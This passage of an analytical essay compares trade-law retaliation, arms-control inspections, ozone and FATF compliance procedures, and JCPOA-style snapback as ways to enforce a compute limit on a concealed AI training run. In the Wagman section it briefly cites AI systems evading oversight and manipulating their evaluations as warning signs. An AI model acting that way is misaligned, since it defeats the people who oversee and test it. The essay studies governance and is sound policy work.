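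They also held, importantly for A, that a member's interest in seeing others obey the rules is enough to bring a case but does not by itself entitle the member to retaliate. The United States had argued that retaliation was an incentive to comply and so did not need precise measurement. The arbitrators agreed that retaliation serves this purpose but rejected the conclusion, because they found nothing in the Understanding to justify punitive measures. Tijmes (2013), in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, observes that the aim of inducing compliance therefore plays practically no role in setting the amount. A complainant with no proven loss might still retaliate if the aim is to make a violator comply, but if the aim is to restore a balance, it arguably has nothing to restore.

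The dispute over the US Anti-Dumping Act of 1916 tested this view on a law that had harmed almost no one. The Act let American companies sue importers for three times their losses if the importers had dumped goods with intent to destroy an American industry. When the WTO ruled against the Act in 2000, no court had yet awarded damages under it. The European Communities, as the EU was known at the WTO, asked for permission to pass a similar law against American companies. The United States replied that the Communities had suffered no loss and therefore could not suspend any of their trade obligations.

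In February 2004 the arbitrators rejected both positions. According to the Japanese trade ministry's summary of the award (METI, 2004), they refused the mirror law because it had no monetary limit and because identical laws can have different economic effects. They also did not accept that the harm was zero, and let Europe count final court judgments against its companies and the sums they paid in settlements, including future ones.

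The European side had also argued that the Act had a chilling effect, with exporters changing their behaviour for fear of being sued. The arbitrators declined to count this effect because nobody could put a reliable figure on it. They took no position on whether it existed, as a footnote to their decision, the WTO's *United States* (2004), makes clear, although people often remember the award as finding that it did not. A case comment from the Jean Monnet Program calls the Act a textbook example of how a rarely applied law can frighten foreign competitors. This may well be right, but it did not give the arbitrators a figure they could use.

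Even the payments the arbitrators were willing to count were hard to establish. Some European companies had settled with Goss, an American printing-press maker, under confidential terms that neither government could obtain. In December 2003 an Iowa court ordered a Japanese firm sued in the same proceedings to pay Goss $31.5 million. The Europeans suggested that the companies that settled could have faced up to $100 million between them. The arbitrators refused to extrapolate and accepted only "credible, verifiable information", according to the WTO decision.

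In *United States*, a legal and economic commentary on the award, Howse and Staiger think the arbitrators read the rule too narrowly. The treaty requires retaliation to be "equivalent" to the impairment, and two things can be equivalent without having the same monetary value. Suspending the same obligation that the other side broke might qualify, especially when the effects on both sides are speculative. They note that the seriousness of the breach also matters under general international law.

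Howse and Staiger also criticize the arbitrators' economic reasoning. The arbitrators measured lost trade, but exporters who face a new tariff may cut their prices and sell nearly as much as before while earning less. Howse and Staiger argue that a consistent test would also estimate the damage to the complaining government's welfare, including political pressure and the cost to workers who have to change jobs. Another option, which the arbitrators rejected, is to measure the violation itself, for example by the size of an unlawful tariff. This would suit AI rather well, because the size of a training run is much easier to state than its effects.

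### The exception for prohibited subsidies

Trade law already requires no proof of harm for one kind of breach. The WTO's agreement on subsidies prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imports. A member can challenge a prohibited subsidy without showing that the subsidy hurt it. Most other subsidies to particular firms or industries are "actionable", meaning that a member can challenge them only by showing adverse effects.

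The permitted responses also differ. Retaliation against an actionable subsidy must be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects". Raja reported that arbitrators using this standard in October 2020 still let the European Union retaliate by up to $3.99 billion a year over American support for Boeing. Article 4.10 allows "appropriate countermeasures" against a prohibited subsidy, and a footnote rules out disproportionate ones. Arbitrators then had to decide how to judge what was appropriate, if not by the harm.

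They first did so in 2000, in a dispute about small passenger jets. Brazil paid part of the interest for foreign buyers of aircraft made by Embraer, and Canada, home of Embraer's competitor Bombardier, wanted to retaliate by C$700 million a year. Tijmes explains that the arbitrators considered a countermeasure appropriate if it effectively induced compliance, which here meant withdrawing the subsidy. They therefore used the amount of the subsidy, even though it might exceed Canada's loss. They worked out the subsidy per aircraft for each model, multiplied it by the number Embraer was likely to deliver, and allowed C$344.2 million a year.

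The arbitrators in the WTO's *Brazil* (2000) also faced a company, Embraer, that held most of the evidence, as A would. They put the burden on Brazil to show that Canada's figure was inappropriate. They presumed good faith when information came from the Brazilian government, unless Canada cast enough doubt on it. But they assumed that Embraer was independent, and when Brazil merely passed on the company's statements, they asked for supporting documents.

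The largest award of this kind came in 2002. American exporters could shelter part of their income from tax by routing sales through foreign subsidiaries called foreign sales corporations. The arbitrators in *US – FSC* allowed the European Communities to retaliate by $4.043 billion a year, roughly the full value of the tax break, without asking how much of it had come at Europe's expense. They reasoned that the United States owed every member full compliance with the ban on export subsidies. This reasoning is close to the idea of an obligation owed to all parties, and it would help A considerably. Howse and Staiger object that the award largely abandoned proportion between retaliation and economic harm. It would also be awkward if a hundred members each claimed the full amount, although Europe was the only complainant in this case.

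Europe began charging extra duties in March 2004, at 5 per cent, and raised them by one percentage point a month. Congress voted to repeal the tax break that October, but did not remove the remaining exceptions until 2006. The duties were only one of several pressures on Congress, but the episode counts against the view that retaliation beyond proven harm must lead to a trade war.

In 2003 the aircraft dispute came back with the parties reversed. Canada had offered cheap loans to a regional airline buying Bombardier jets. Brazil asked for $3.36 billion in countermeasures and the arbitrator allowed $247,797,000, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS222*. The subsidy came to about $206 million, and the arbitrator added 20 per cent because Canada had said it did not intend to withdraw the subsidy. Neither Brazil nor Canada ever used its authorisation against the other.

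Arbitrators moved back towards measured harm in 2009, in *US – Upland Cotton*. Brazil had challenged prohibited American export credit guarantees and actionable payments to cotton growers, and sought about $2.5 billion in total. The arbitrators held that even countermeasures against a prohibited subsidy should reflect its trade-distorting effect on the complainant. They allowed $147.3 million a year for the payments to growers. They also allowed $147.4 million for the guarantees, based on 2006 figures and adjustable by a formula.

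The outcome looks a lot like the bargain that Schwartz and Sykes described. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it kept most of its own programme, and in 2014 it ended the dispute with a final payment of $300 million. This was a reasonable way to settle a dispute about cotton, but a government that fears another country's AI model is dangerous would presumably not accept yearly payments in exchange for letting it keep running.

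### A wins and may retaliate by nothing

Suppose A and B had copied the WTO's ordinary rules into their AI agreement. A brings a complaint about the hidden run and proves it. The panel presumes that the breach impaired A's benefits, and B cannot rebut this by pointing out that the model has hurt nobody. The panel rules for A and gives B a reasonable period to comply, although the run is over and the model already exists.

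If B does nothing, A asks to retaliate, and the arbitrators ask what A is losing. A's exports have not fallen. Its interest in B's compliance was enough to bring the case but does not count towards the amount. Its fear of the model resembles the chilling effect of the 1916 Act, which may have been real but could not be verifiably valued in money. Arbitrators who would not count lost fertiliser sales to banana growers are also unlikely to count what A chose to spend on an emergency programme. They therefore set the level of retaliation at zero.

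A could ask for a formula instead of a sum. In July 2022 an arbitrator gave Canada an economic model of trade flows for calculating retaliation if the United States applied unlawful duties to Canadian goods in the future, as CSCB's *WTO circulates arbitration decision in US-Canada paper dispute* reports. A similar formula could apply once B's company releases its AI model and takes customers from A's companies. But that would compensate A for ordinary competition, which the training limit was not meant to prevent, and would still leave out the danger that prompted the limit.

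Arbitrators could at least reach an amount above zero by following the early subsidy cases and pricing the breach instead of the harm. The amount would be tiny, however. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.2 million hours of work by H100 chips running at half speed. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run would cost about $4.4 million, and the part above the limit about $3.3 million. Adding 20 per cent for defiance, as in the Canadian case, brings the second figure to about $4 million. A company that wanted the model would treat this as a small licence fee. Subsidies are different because the amount of the subsidy is roughly what the violator spends to distort trade, whereas the electricity and chip time for a training run may be worth far less than the finished model.

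Defenders of the harm rule can say that a zero award is correct if the run was harmless, and that A should not be compensated for its worry. That would be fair if A could find out whether the model was harmless. But if B's company refuses access, a rule that counts only verified harm rewards it for refusing. In the 1916 Act case, too, the missing facts were in confidential papers, and the complainant bore the consequences.

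Schwartz and Sykes acknowledge that sanctions limited to future harm might encourage governments to cheat in the hope that nobody notices. They reply that flagrant cheating has been uncommon in trade, and that many disputes concern honest disagreements over vague terms. Domestic politics, reputation and the threat of retaliation already deter clear violations. Trade barriers are also fairly visible, since most are laws or regulations and the exporters who lose business complain. This defence of modest sanctions depends on breaches being noticed. A hidden training run has no exporter to complain about it, and it damages B's reputation only if somebody finds out.

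Schwartz and Sykes say that a property rule is likely to be better than a liability rule when breaking the promise is always inefficient, and supporters of a training limit think that exceeding it is close to such a case. An agreement with only two parties also avoids the problem of obtaining consent from dozens of governments. Someone who thinks most runs above the limit are harmless could still favour a price. But B would have to announce the run and pay, and a government that hides a run has not offered to pay.

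### Enforcing AI rules through trade

States can also use trade restrictions as a sanction without measuring harm as the WTO does. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation should certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation bodies audit how well states oversee their airlines. It would check that a state had adopted the agreed rules and was enforcing them on its companies. Participating states would ban imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips. According to a review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Trager and colleagues suggested a training threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same as the upper limit in the example.

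Under this scheme, B would lose its certificate for failing to meet the standard, so A would not have to show any loss. The sanction could be severe if B exports a lot of software or goods designed with AI, so governments might hesitate to impose it over a single run, especially one that B's own regulator had missed. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a supplier three steps back in the supply chain had used a forbidden model.

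An import ban could itself break WTO rules if B is a member. A would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests, which covers measures taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that panels may review whether such an emergency exists. It found that one did and ruled for Russia. An undiscussed training run by an otherwise friendly government would be much harder to justify as an emergency, so A and B would be wise to state in their agreement that neither will challenge such a ban at the WTO.

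Others would put AI rules into ordinary trade agreements. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, argue that a global AI treaty is improbable and that governments should start with bilateral deals. They propose that the parties notify each other of AI safety incidents that may cross borders, and that a standing committee be able to update technical definitions and conduct joint audits. They also show that current agreements fall far short of this, with only 18 making any provision for AI, mostly in language about cooperation and best efforts. A party can hardly breach a promise to endeavour to cooperate, so for now most of these clauses give A nothing to enforce.

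Labour rules in trade agreements suggest that drafters of binding clauses should avoid making enforcement depend on proof of an economic effect. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under a regional trade agreement that forbade governments to neglect their labour laws "in a manner affecting trade". In 2017 the panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight worksites, but the United States lost because it had not proved the necessary effect on trade. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 has a separate procedure for factories that deny workers the right to organise. It allows penalties in proportion to the severity of the denial, and the complaining government does not have to calculate lost sales. An AI chapter could similarly tie penalties to the size of the training run, the length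 of the concealment or a refusal to admit inspectors.

A and B would need a forum to enforce any such clause, and one government can disable a forum, as happened at the WTO. Its Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has lacked them since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. By 2025 the United States had rejected a proposal to start filling the seats more than eighty times. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The ruling then has no binding effect, and the winner never reaches the arbitration over how much it may retaliate. China and the European Union belong to a group that has agreed to use arbitrators for appeals in the meantime, but the United States does not. In 2021 the European Union also gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case in this way. If A and B are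 the United States and China, an agreement that relied on the WTO's ordinary procedure would let either of them stop a case by appealing.

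## The view that a treaty body should judge compliance

A and B could set up their own organisation instead of relying on the WTO. Its staff would check how the parties behave, and its members would decide when one of them has broken the rules. At present, no institution has the job of finding out whether accusations about AI are true. For example, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models, and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

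On the treaty-body view, A would take its evidence about the hidden run to a standing organisation, whose inspectors would compare what B did with what B had promised. A would not have to claim a loss, because the only question is whether B complied. Under some treaties A would not have to complain, since the organisation's own staff can open a case. If the organisation finds against B, it normally asks B to correct the violation, then suspends some of B's treaty privileges, and in grave cases refers the matter to the United Nations. Governments have used such procedures for decades to control nuclear material, chemical weapons and gases that destroy the ozone layer.

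### Nuclear material, and what inspectors cannot verify

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks that these states use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, the response to a violation does not depend on whether the violation caused damage. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the problem at once and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to it, as Fisher (2023) notes.

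*IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, from the Arms Control Association, emphasises that the IAEA Statute uses "shall" at each stage of reporting, so inspectors, the Director General and the Board are all obliged to pass a violation on. But the Statute does not define non-compliance, and another Arms Control Association article points out that the Board is a political body that need not accept every report it receives. The Statute reserves some Board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so an accused state may well be on the Board. It cannot block the decision alone, because each Board member has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions.

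Paragraph 19 of the agency's model safeguards agreement would be more useful to A. It lets the Board make the same reports when inspectors cannot confirm that a state has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) draws on a negotiating history that the US government kept classified until the 1990s, which says the negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act even when it could not definitively find non-compliance. Inspectors are more likely to find that material is missing without explanation than to find a finished bomb.

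Carlson does not think ignorance alone is enough. In his view, the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. Others would restrict the agency further. *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), from the legal blog *Arms Control Law*, argued that the agency had overstepped its powers in its reports on Iran. In those reports, the agency confirmed that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but said it could not give credible assurance about undeclared material. On Carlson's reading, the agency must look at both, because otherwise a state could escape the ban on weapons by not declaring its material. B's undeclared data centre raises the same problem.

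Under trade law, B's company gains by refusing access, because A then has nothing to measure. With a rule like paragraph 19, the refusal would help A's case instead. If B would not open the site, or if the site's logs had disappeared, the treaty body could report that it was unable to verify B's compliance, and it would not have to establish how large the run was. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a stricter version of this rule. When its technical staff cannot be sufficiently sure that AI hardware is not being used for prohibited training, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off.

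The finding would still be narrower than A might like. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) distinguishes non-compliance with a safeguards agreement, which the agency has authority to determine, from a breach of the NPT. Likewise, under an AI agreement, a finding that B had failed to declare a run would not by itself establish that the run exceeded the upper limit.

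A report does not hurt B much directly, either. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions* that the agency has practically no formal sanctions beyond the few measures in its Statute. A report mainly alerts every other government, and any severe response depends on the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. According to Carlson, the agency had reported six states by 2022 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), none of which had a veto. The NPT allows the five permanent members to keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards, so the system has never had to deal with a violation by one of them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face that problem from the start, because both have a veto.

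### Chemical weapons, and the right to inspect a suspected site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives A a more direct way to find out. Under Article IX, A can ask B to clarify anything that looks suspicious, and B has ten days to answer. A can also send its question through the 41-state Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours, and B again has ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the matter. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, A can request a special session of all the parties.

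A can demand a challenge inspection without going through any of this first. Inspectors may then visit any facility or location in B's territory, and B has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 governments) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither A nor B may vote. To discourage abuse, the Council reviews each request afterwards and can consider making a state that misused its right pay for the inspection. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

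An AI agreement could copy the convention's voting rule but not its timetable. B receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site, which makes five days in all. Traces of a chemical agent can survive five days of cleaning, but B could send a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, about 670 gigabytes, over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about an hour and a half. The convention also lets B protect its secrets during the visit by covering equipment and logging off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in other ways. Inspectors looking for an undeclared training run would learn very little from logged-off computers.

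Under Article XII, if B ignores a request to put things right, the Conference of all the parties may restrict or suspend B's rights under the convention. Where prohibited activities may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the convention, the Conference may recommend collective measures, including sanctions, and it must bring especially grave cases to the UN. "Damage" here means damage to the convention's purpose rather than a particular state's losses, and it need only be possible. Secretly ignoring a training limit would meet a test like this fairly easily.

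All these duties fall on governments. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention for its 193 members, cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for review. Inspectors from an AI treaty body would similarly depend on B to let them into its company's sites, so the agreement should require each party to pass a law giving inspectors access to private sites.

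### Ozone, and help before penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties adopted their permanent procedure for dealing with violations in 1992, and designed it to be less confrontational than a court. A party that doubts another's compliance writes to the secretariat with supporting information, and the accused party has about three months to reply. The secretariat can also raise a problem it notices in a party's reports. A party can also report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and finds it cannot.

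A committee of ten parties considers the case and looks for an amicable solution. A state involved in the case can take part in the discussion, but it may not help write or adopt the recommendations, even if it belongs to the committee. The committee then reports to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do, drawing on an agreed list of measures. The parties can offer help with money, technology, training or data collection, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the protocol, such as its trading rights.

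Self-reporting may be the most useful part for an AI agreement. If B's regulator discovered the company's run before A did, it would have a reason to come forward, since it could expect help with metering data centres instead of an immediate fight over sanctions. A three-month deadline would be far too long, because the run in the example takes 23 days.

The protocol also dealt mostly with a different kind of violator. Many of its parties were poor countries that needed money and equipment to replace the chemicals, and a dedicated fund paid for much of this. A state with a thousand advanced chips in an undeclared building presumably doesn't need help paying for monitoring equipment such as an electricity meter.

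### Public lists

Even without a treaty, a body can pressure a state by publishing its opinion of how well the state enforces the rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, does this for money laundering. Evaluators from other countries grade a state's laws against 40 recommendations and grade how well those laws work in practice. A state with sufficiently poor grades generally gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF can call on governments to take countermeasures against them.

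The FATF can list a country without identifying any laundered money or a victim. The listing can still be expensive for the country, because foreign banks become more careful about dealing with it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The effect is difficult to estimate, since a country with weak financial supervision may also be losing investors for other reasons, but even half that reduction would be large enough to concern a finance minister.

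An AI list could name the states that would probably fail to notice a large undeclared training run. B's hidden run would be good evidence that B belonged on the list, whether its government had ordered the run or missed it, so A could avoid arguing about attribution. Chip sellers and cloud companies would then have to do what banks do in finance, and they might if governments required it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits. Trager thinks a new AI standards organisation modelled on the boards that govern global finance is realistic in the short term. But the FATF's lists have mostly contained small and middle-sized economies, and it is much less clear that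 a list would influence the United States or China, where everyone else wants to sell.

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's group on risk, makes a stronger proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Fortune, September 2026). She argues that the two governments need not agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps must slow down or stop when those signs appear. Her examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that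 compliance becomes the sensible strategy.

Under Wagman's scheme, B would break the agreement by carrying on after a warning sign, even if the model never did anything wrong. This avoids the injury requirement, but governments will argue about whether a sign has appeared. Outsiders can observe a building's electricity use, but only the developer knows how much of its research is done by AI. Wagman acknowledges that independent evaluators inside companies solve this problem within the laboratory but not between rival states. Someone acceptable to both governments would still have to decide when the brakes apply.

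### Do violators need help or punishment?

These procedures rest on different ideas about why states break their promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of the managerial school, argued in their 1993 article *On Compliance* that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, states usually fail because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the necessary social and economic changes take time. They thought that punishing such a state achieves little, that sanctions are hard to organise, and that powerful states use them selectively. They preferred openness about what each party is doing, technical help, and continuing discussion in which a government has to justify itself to the others.

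George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, the main statement of the enforcement school. They accepted that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but suspected that this is because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the punishment needed to prevent it. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that help and persuasion would sustain a deep one.

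Suppose, to use an example that is not theirs, that a secret run is worth $100 million to B and the treaty body has a one-in-four chance of discovering and proving it. A penalty deters B only if it costs more than $400 million, because B expects to pay it only a quarter of the time. If better inspections raise the chance to four in five, the penalty only needs to cost more than $125 million. An official caution costs B almost nothing, so it would not deter B even if detection were certain.

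A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about as deep as an agreement can get, because it would make the leading companies stop what they are spending most of their money on. On this reasoning, the success of the ozone regime is weak evidence that a similar procedure would work for AI. The argument depends, however, on B wanting to cheat. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right and both governments see it, each mainly needs to know that the other is holding back, and good inspections matter more than heavy penalties. But a government that believes it is about to win the race will probably judge its interests differently.

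A also has a practical reason to begin with questions, because it does not know how far B's government was involved. The managerial approach suits a government embarrassed by a company's violation, while the enforcement approach suits one running a secret programme. A treaty body can ask for an explanation and see how B responds. A government that was itself deceived has good reason to open the site quickly and hand over the company's records, so if B takes three weeks to grant access, its government probably knew. Asking first does A little harm if the deadlines are short, but a great deal if they give B time to finish the training run.

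### A timetable in hours and days

Scher and colleagues modeled their draft agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened its deadlines. Under Article XI, A notifies B of its concern and informs the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. B must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the convention allows. If the explanation does not satisfy A, A can ask the Council to help resolve the matter and request a challenge inspection under Article X.

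The inspection request requires credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Council approves the inspection, B must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may keep the site under surveillance, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The technical body selects the inspectors from lists it keeps ready, and both A and B must approve them. If A raised the matter on the tenth day of a 23-day run, B's explanation would be due on the fifteenth. If the Council then approved the inspection promptly, inspectors could enter on the sixteenth, leaving a week to stop the training. However, the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so a slow Council could use up that week.

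The 24 hours are long enough to copy a model but not to hide a data centre, because moving a thousand chips with their racks, cabling and cooling past a surveillance team would be extremely difficult. These inspections are therefore better at proving that an undeclared cluster exists than at recovering what it produced.

No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, which is not many for a large country. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts at full power, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. Inspectors cannot search every warehouse, so A needs good intelligence before it uses one of the 20. Article X is meant to help provide it. It forbids parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of observation, or to deliberately conceal things from them. It also protects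 whistleblowers, offers them and their families asylum, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them.

But another clause in the article undermines some of this by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering or withholding any of it. If B is China, China would receive any evidence A submits about it, so a careful government would not submit its best evidence. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but does not explain how to do that while withholding nothing.

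If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the draft's "protective actions", which may include sabotage and force. It can do this even if A has lost nothing. Retaliating against a whistleblower is also a violation and can bring the same measures.

### What the inspectors could check

Inspectors can decide a case only if they can test compliance with the rule. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum by American, Chinese and European researchers, focuses on how governments can turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary ways of checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers say that the techniques vary in maturity and need more testing. The United Nations'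 *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives examples of what such methods might involve, including audits by people with access to the developer, software records that are difficult to falsify, and mechanisms in the hardware. It considers the amount, location and use of computing power to be verifiable now or in the near future.

That is encouraging for a FLOP limit, because inspectors could use chip counts, power bills and logs to test a claim that a site has done fewer than 10^24 operations of training. A claim that a model is safe is much harder to test. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident, and maintain that governments can constrain the whole process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Their proposal fits reasonably well with that of Shih and colleagues, who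 present their paper as preparation for dialogue between the two countries, since an auditor needs both a rule and a test. Both proposals depend on the auditor having access to the site, however, and the draft by Scher and colleagues makes access surprisingly hard to get if B has never declared the site.

### When the accused has a vote

The draft's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others later. It can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so if the United States wants to inspect a Chinese site, China can block the inspection by voting no. Finding a violation also requires consensus, so China would have to agree that it was guilty. If Japan accuses China, Japan does not even have a vote. China and the United States can also shield smaller countries under their protection.

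B would not obviously breach the draft agreement by refusing in this way, because it would only be using a vote that the agreement gave it. By contrast, a state that turns inspectors away under the Chemical Weapons Convention visibly breaks the convention.

The draft is stricter about declared training than about suspected hidden training. A declared run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so it can't go ahead if the two governments disagree. A disagreement also blocks inspection of a suspected hidden site, so a company that hides its run needs only one government's support to avoid inspection.

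Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they want the Council to reflect where power over AI lies, and because they think great powers will join only if the terms suit their security interests. The United States and China would also each run independent verification, so each would still have its own information if the other used its veto. This argument is partly right, since a majority vote in Vienna or The Hague could not force China to admit inspectors. But the vote would produce an official refusal, which A could show to other governments when asking them to join in sanctions. Without one, A could offer them only its own intelligence, which B would deny.

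Drafters could borrow the convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, with neither A nor B voting. The Council would then need more than two members, because otherwise nobody could vote in a dispute between A and B. Drafters could also add a clause like paragraph 19. If the Council had not approved an inspection within, say, 48 hours, the technical body would have to publish a statement that it could not verify B's compliance. Drafters would have to exempt this statement from each Council member's veto over the technical body's decisions.

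Two great powers might prefer to do without a council. AMC Insights (2026), a briefing from Uppsala University, describes how American and Soviet inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by watching the gates of each other's factories, including a Hercules plant in Utah. The treaty also gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and no committee had to approve them. The 20 inspections in the AI draft could work the same way, with A free to use them as it chose. But the missile inspections covered only sites that the two governments had listed in the treaty documents. B's data centre is not on any list, and a right to enter any building that A finds suspicious would go well beyond what the two governments gave each other in 1987.

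## The view that consequences should be fixed in advance

Even if A's inspectors got into the building, the parties would still have to decide how to respond to what the inspectors found, and B could spend months arguing about it. Supporters of a fourth approach would settle the response when the parties sign. The agreement would define a breach and attach a consequence that takes effect unless enough governments act to stop it, so A would not have to measure the harm or win a vote.

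Builders and their clients also fix consequences in advance. A contractor may agree to pay a fixed sum, known as liquidated damages, for every day a bridge opens late, because the loss from the delay is real but hard to prove. This approach suits a hidden training run fairly well, since nobody can put a figure on what A has lost. Before the first breach, neither A nor B knows which of them will be accused, so both have a reason to choose a consequence they could tolerate whether accusing or accused. Once B has broken the agreement, it wants leniency, and A may want to grant it if a confrontation looks damaging. If B expects this leniency, A's threats will not deter it.

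### A veto turned round

The best-known consequence fixed in advance is in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. In return, Security Council resolution 2231 ended the UN sanctions contained in six earlier resolutions. If Iran later broke the deal, restoring those sanctions in the ordinary way would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

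Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* how the drafters got round this with a procedure known as snapback. Any state taking part in the deal may notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must. If the draft is vetoed or gets too few votes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A single permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by voting no, and none can prevent their return.

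The WTO uses a similar device. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This rule ended the GATT practice of losing parties blocking rulings.

With a clause like this, A could complain about the hidden run without showing harm or, strictly speaking, evidence. A might have to try other steps first, though. Under the JCPOA, a dissatisfied party had to begin with a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve the issue unless its members agreed to take longer. In January 2020 they extended the time limit without setting a new one.

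### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and Britain started that earlier procedure on 14 January 2020 but waited more than five and a half years before using snapback. Iran made little effort to hide its position during that time. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites the IAEA's findings that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and had exceeded the permitted stockpile of 202.8 kilograms nearly 50 times over.

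The three governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before resolution 2231 was due to end. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, so the deadline may have had some effect, but the three did not think this was enough. On 19 September the draft to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, so no veto was needed to defeat it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan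 of Action*. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the UN Secretariat told member states that the sanctions applied again.

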